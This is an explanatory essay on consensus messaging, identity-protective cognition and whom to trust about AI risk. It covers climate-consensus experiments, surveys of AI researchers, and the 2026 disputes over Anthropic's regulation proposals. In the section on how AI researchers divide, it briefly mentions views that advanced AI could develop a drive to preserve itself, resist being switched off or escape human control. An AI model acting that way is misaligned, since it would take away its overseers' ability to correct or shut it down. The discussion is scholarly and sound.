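If people underestimate the consensus, an obvious response is to tell them about it. A consensus message tells people what share of scientists agree on a claim, such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening." Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, and his co-authors argue that such messages raise people's estimates of the consensus, which makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and that those beliefs raise support for action. They call this the gateway belief model.

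Van der Linden and colleagues' first experiment, in 2015, had 1,104 participants. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised their estimates of that consensus by 12.8 percentage points. Kahan confirmed this figure from the data but denied that the experiment showed much else. By van der Linden and colleagues' account, he compared the people who saw the message with those who didn't and found no significant difference in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He concluded that the later steps, from perceived consensus to beliefs and from beliefs to support for action, were only correlations.

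They replied that he should have used a more sensitive test, comparing how much each person changed, and that a chain of influence can exist even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also pointed out that the control group had only 115 people. Even in their own analysis, the effects on support for action and on belief that climate change is happening were not statistically significant by the usual standard. So they ran the experiment again with 6,301 Americans, about half of whom saw the message.

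Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues later tested a similar message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The table gives the results of both studies. The effect size *d* is the difference between the message and control groups divided by a measure of how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

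| Outcome | Change with message, US | Change in control group, US | *d*, US | *d*, 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that it is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

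The American effects look about twice as large, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies calculated them. Van der Linden and colleagues divided the differences between groups by the variation in how much people changed their answers, which is small because most people barely change within one survey. Većkalov and colleagues compared answers given after the message. Dividing the American differences by the variation in people's answers instead gives an effect of about 0.12 on belief in human causation and about 0.05 on support for action. The two studies then agree closely on everything except perceived consensus, where the international participants could raise their estimates less because they started at 85%.

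Većkalov and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses, which pool many experiments and found similar results, with a substantial effect on perceived consensus (0.56) and small ones on belief and worry (0.09 to 0.12). One of them found no effect on support for public action. So if Kahan thought the messages change nothing beyond perceived consensus, he was wrong, but he was right to doubt their practical importance. A difference of 0.08 on a seven-point scale is tiny, though a sentence that costs almost nothing to print can be worthwhile even if its effect is small.

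The evidence that these effects form a causal chain is also weaker than the evidence for each effect. Researchers randomly assigned the message but not the change in perceived consensus, so people who raised their estimate and also worried more might have done both for some other reason, such as wanting to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Czarnek and Kossowska found that perceived consensus predicted attitudes to vaccines very well in a survey. But when their experimental messages raised perceived consensus, the increase lasted at least a week and neither attitudes nor intentions to get vaccinated changed significantly.

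Asking the same question before and after a message can distort the result. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tested messages about medical cannabis. The initial questions appeared to alter the messages' effect, and many ratings moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

Outside experiments, people also hear claims that contradict the consensus message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, participants saw the message together with a real petition claiming that no consensus exists, and most of the message's benefit disappeared. Warning people about such tactics preserved up to two thirds of the benefit.

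### What the consensus experiments refute

Van der Linden and colleagues say that the 2011 thesis predicts that people who hear about a consensus will move further apart. If it does, the prediction has failed. In the American replication, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, and the message's effects on the other beliefs did not differ reliably by ideology. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people who distrust climate scientists also moved toward the consensus. An earlier experiment had found a backfire effect among Americans with extreme free-market views, but a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

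The 2011 paper itself, however, concluded only that spreading sound information, including evidence of what scientists believe, is "not enough", because people recognise its soundness selectively. The tiny effects on support for action fit that conclusion very well, but the results fit the paper's explanation less well. If people were quick to dismiss unwelcome evidence about experts, conservatives should have resisted the 97% figure, but on average they accepted a good deal of it.

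Conservatives may have resisted a little. They start with lower estimates, so they have more room to move, but Većkalov and colleagues note that if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75%, the left-leaning one is likely to move more. Selective recognition would produce this difference if it reduced how far people moved without stopping them, but so would different levels of trust in whoever reports the figure.

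None of this contradicts the author experiment, because accepting a percentage is different from accepting a person as an expert. A consensus message names no scientist whose motives people can question. To accept it, people have to believe something about what others think, which van der Linden and colleagues suggest is less threatening than changing their own minds. A hierarchical individualist can report that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think that Linden and the rest of the 97% are wrong. He may even take such agreement as a sign of bias, which would fit Orchinik and colleagues' results.

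Most people also don't raise their estimates all the way to the figure they are given. Someone who goes from 60% to 80% still believes that a fifth of climate scientists dissent, and can regard that fifth as the real experts.

Czarnek and Kossowska offer a related explanation for their own results, that people who distrust scientists can learn what scientists think without caring about it. The idea is sensible, but they found no evidence in their experiments that the messages worked better on people with more trust. Van der Linden and colleagues call the choice between the two theories a "false dilemma", and they seem right, because people can learn from a statistic and still judge individual scientists by their conclusions.

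### The proposed remedies

The 2011 paper suggested three ways to help people consider scientific information more fairly. One was to affirm their identities by showing that the information is compatible with something they value. For example, people who admire industry might take evidence of warming more seriously if they heard that nuclear power could help. The most direct test of this idea is the geoengineering experiment described earlier, which Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues reported in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, and its results favour the idea. The evidence for tailoring messages to an audience more generally is weaker. *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large American trial, cites a 2025 experiment by Gligorić and colleagues in which messages tailored to conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

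Another suggestion was to show people experts with diverse values on each side of a debate, so that no position seems to belong to one group. The HPV experiment supports this, since disagreement narrowed when the experts took unexpected sides. People may have been reasoning sensibly, because an expert who argues against the usual view of his own group is less likely to be speaking out of loyalty. The remedy would work either way, but it requires real experts who are willing to disagree with their own group. Hicks and Lobato's results also suggest that a brief statement of shared priorities won't substitute for such experts.

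The remaining proposal, narrative framing, was to tell stories whose heroes, villains and moral stakes appeal to the audience's culture. The best recent evidence on fitting climate messages to an audience comes from *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates, and an appeal to keep American land pure also did well. However, the effects varied little between parties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that communicators need a different story for each group. The messages were short texts, so a longer narrative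 might work differently.

The trial planned in *Preregistration* should test some of these ideas on trust itself. Its 20 messages include the stories of a former Republican congressman and a television meteorologist who stopped doubting climate change, and a quiz meant to show people what they have in common with climate scientists. The researchers had collected no data when they registered the plan in April 2026. They plan to measure competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately, which should show whether a message makes scientists seem more honest or only more knowledgeable.

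## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Kahan and his co-authors could say that some of their respondents were wrong about the experts, because the National Academy of Sciences had reported on every topic in their survey. No comparable report settles whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and well-known researchers disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero. Nobody can accept both estimates, so doubting either researcher is not in itself an error.

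The survey in the 2011 study couldn't be repeated directly for AI risk, because there is no expert consensus for people to misjudge. Researchers could still run the author experiment, because it doesn't depend on which conclusion is right. But they would have to decide what credentials an expert on AI risk should have, and people disagree about that too.

### Competing claims to authority

LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but LeCun dismisses the idea. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay from an online forum, makes a good case for listening to them, because they backed neural networks through years of slow progress, when most of their colleagues preferred another approach, and turned out to be right. However,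 the essay also argues that the three chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks work, and that they failed to foresee how fast AI would progress. Knowing how to build a technology is also different from knowing how it will affect the world. Because there are only three of them, and they trained and worked together, their two-to-one split is weak evidence for either side.

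Safety researchers have a more direct claim to expertise, because they study how AI systems could go wrong and know the arguments in detail. But many joined the field because they were already worried, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to enter it, much as theologians' agreement that God exists partly reflects who chooses to study theology.

Employees of AI companies can see models that outsiders cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can't be safely released. Outsiders can't easily check this belief, and the employees have a financial stake in how people see their companies. Professional forecasters are more independent and keep public records of their accuracy. But those records cover questions that resolve within a few years, and accuracy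 on them may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

The economist Tyler Cowen proposed national security specialists instead in a 2023 Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in *Who are the real AI experts?* He pointed out that they deal with dangerous risks all the time, and that he hadn't seen many of them resign to warn about AI. They understand how destructive acts spread through a society, which few computer scientists study. But their silence in 2023 is weak evidence about AI risk, since many of them may not have looked into the question. Economists can draw on the history of earlier technologies, but this helps only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.

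Cowen thinks people's views on AI usually rest on their priors. His own priors include the beliefs that decentralized social systems are fairly robust and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He then asks who is an expert at judging which priors are more realistic. No degree or prize qualifies anyone to decide that, and two people with different priors could sincerely disagree about whether Hinton or LeCun has the better judgement.

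### How AI researchers divide

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of them.

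| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many of the sceptics do not dismiss the subject.

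The survey had a response rate of about 10% and included only about ten safety researchers, so we can't tell from it how common each view is in the field. But the table shows that someone who counts only safety researchers as experts will report near-unanimous concern, while someone who counts only industry engineers will report mild scepticism.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

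This may be true, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Respondents' opinions barely changed after they read a short passage in the survey, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Each camp can therefore accuse the other of not knowing the relevant subject.

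### Public attitudes to AI and its scientists

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021, using versions of Kahan's scales. They also surveyed 425 "technology workers", who were master's students finishing an AI course. Most had technical jobs, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI.

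People with more individualistic values tended to support the use of AI, as they do with many technologies. So did people with more egalitarian values, although they are usually warier of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken some social hierarchies.

If individualism and egalitarianism both make people more favourable to AI, the two groups that the 2011 study compared may not differ much on it, because hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians each hold one of the two values. The widest gap would be between egalitarian individualists, who hold both, and hierarchical communitarians, who hold neither. The 2011 study's headline comparison left out these two groups. The predicted gaps are only an inference, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed each value separately.

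Attitudes to AI also differ from ratings of experts. The survey covered uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and predictive policing, and someone who welcomes all of these can still find Hinton's warnings credible.

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted these views much less well than it predicted views of climate scientists. Distrust of AI scientists was therefore relatively widespread and not very partisan at the time, though that may have changed during the political disputes of 2026. The survey also asked about AI scientists as one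 group, so it can't show whether people prefer the ones who agree with them.

A scientist's party can affect how much people trust them, even when people aren't told what the scientist concluded. In *Public perception of scientists*, an experiment on choosing scientific advisers, Republicans and Democrats both favoured scientists from their own party, although Democrats slightly preferred independents. If the public comes to associate the two sides of the AI debate with the two parties, trust in AI experts could split along party lines too.

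### An experiment on AI experts

None of these surveys tests whether people judge AI experts by their conclusions, so applying the 2011 result to AI is an extrapolation. A direct test would apply outcome switching to AI by varying an expert's stated view of catastrophic risk.

An experiment on AI risk could follow the improved design described earlier. It would first measure how likely participants think an AI catastrophe is and how many AI researchers they think agree. The expert could be a fictional professor of computer science with a major prize. In one version she argues that advanced AI could well escape human control and kill most people, and in another that this is extremely unlikely. A neutral version would be included for comparison, and participants would rate her knowledge and honesty separately.

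The experiment should also vary her employer, because many prominent commentators on AI risk work for companies that sell AI. Half the participants would read that she works only for a university, and half that she also works for a large AI company. If people are worried about conflicts of interest, participants of every outlook should rate her as less honest when she has the company job. If they are protecting an identity, the effect of her conclusion should differ between groups, even among participants who began with the same beliefs about AI.

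If the groups gave similar ratings, that might only mean they hadn't yet taken sides on AI. Running the experiment early would still give researchers a baseline, which it is too late to get for climate change. They could repeat the experiment later to see whether ratings diverge as AI becomes more political.

### Interests and identity

People can distrust an expert because the expert gains from being believed, or because the expert's claim threatens a group they belong to. A dispute in November 2026 mostly involved the first kind of distrust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, outlined possible legislation for the most advanced AI. His proposals included required risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen report that he also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before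 a new model can help develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

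This objection would apply to the head of any leading AI company, whatever his values. People could also test it by checking whether an actual bill exempts small developers. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day, but that doesn't answer Sacks, because large companies share an interest in rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. But even if Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, that doesn't show that the danger is small. Sacks also didn't simply claim that AI is harmless. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he had told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI.

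Some people who want more regulation distrust Amodei for similar reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

Other criticism is more about identity. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that critics accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" as well as regulatory capture. Calling someone a "doomer" can be a way to dismiss them as a member of a tribe. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) wrote that Washington has always seen Silicon Valley as "culturally strange". That could lead Washington to distrust Silicon Valley's executives regardless of what they stood to gain.

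The two kinds of distrust can also mix. An individualist may be quick to suspect a company that asks for regulation, and an egalitarian one that says regulation is unnecessary. It is useful to check whether people apply the same standard to both sides. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount reassurance from people who sell AI.

Another November dispute shows that the camps do not fit neatly into the 2011 worldviews. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized just before Anthropic's shares began trading, said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge much like Sacks's. The signatories included the safety researchers Nate Soares and Yampolskiy, the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben, and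 Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

On a topic like climate change, we might expect McKibben and Verdon to trust different experts. Here they agreed about Anthropic, though possibly for opposite reasons. A safety researcher can think Anthropic's warnings are true and its conduct therefore reckless, while an accelerationist can think the warnings are exaggerated and help Anthropic gain power. Their agreement is a counterexample to a simple mapping from cultural values to views, but it doesn't test the theory of identity-protective cognition, because nobody measured the signatories' values and prominent people who sign statements are not typical of the public.

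### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a way for people without scientific training to decide whom to trust. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, recommends checking three things about a person who makes a scientific claim:

- **Expertise:** Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the relevant field.
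- **Honesty:** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, misleading use of data and misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility:** Trustworthy experts submit their work to their peers and respond to criticism. People who keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without answering the refutation, fail this test.

Anderson says laypeople should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the research, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. She advises them to accept a consensus if there is one, and otherwise to suspend judgement. She thinks the criteria are easy to apply to climate change, and cites Kahan's work to help explain why many Americans still fail to reach the right answer.

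Suppose a layperson applies these criteria to Hinton and LeCun. Both are at the top of Anderson's ranking if the relevant field is machine learning, but they may rank much lower if it is AI safety or the effects of technology on society. The criteria don't include a way to choose the field. On honesty, LeCun's years leading AI research at Facebook are a possible conflict of interest, which is a reason to give his word somewhat less weight but doesn't show that he is wrong.

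Epistemic responsibility is more promising, because a layperson can see whether each man answers the other's arguments even if they can't judge the answers. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, claims that some of the scientists who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. Soares and Yudkowsky are on one side of the dispute, so readers have reason to check this for themselves. Much of the debate takes place in interviews, essays and social media posts. Anderson considers it a warning sign when people take ideas to the press before making the case to experts, so a strict reading of her rule could disqualify people on both sides.

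The test for consensus gives the clearest result, which is that experts have no consensus on AI risk. More than 300 AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that serious experts hold this view, but because the statement isn't a survey, they don't show what share of experts do. Anderson makes a similar point about a petition against climate science with some 31,000 signatures, few of them from people with relevant doctorates, though the AI statement's signatories are much better qualified.

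Anderson's advice would be to suspend judgement, which is reasonable for a layperson deciding what to believe. It is less helpful to a voter or legislator, who has to support some policy in the meantime, even if that policy is to do nothing. A 5% chance of catastrophe might justify strict rules even though the catastrophe is unlikely. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which Anderson says scientists have no special expertise.

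Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their supplement that disagreement among experts is itself worrying, because it shows that companies are building powerful systems in a field with immature foundations. They are right that this disagreement doesn't show that AI is safe. But immature foundations are also a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster.

### The charge of identity protection

Each side in the dispute over AI risk can accuse the other of rejecting an expert because of its identity. Someone worried about AI can say that accelerationists dismiss Hinton because caution would threaten a movement they belong to. An accelerationist can reply that safety researchers dismiss LeCun because their friends, careers and sense of purpose depend on the danger being real. Both explanations are plausible, and the 2011 study supports neither over the other, since it found that people on both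 sides favoured authors who agreed with them.

The charge is also hard to prove against a particular person. The experiment compared groups, and someone with different prior beliefs could reject the same expert without wishing to protect an identity. Even if the charge is true, it explains only why a person holds a belief, and people can believe true things for bad reasons. Egalitarian communitarians in 2011 were much more willing to accept the climate scientist who warned of high risk, but that did not weaken the evidence for human-caused warming.
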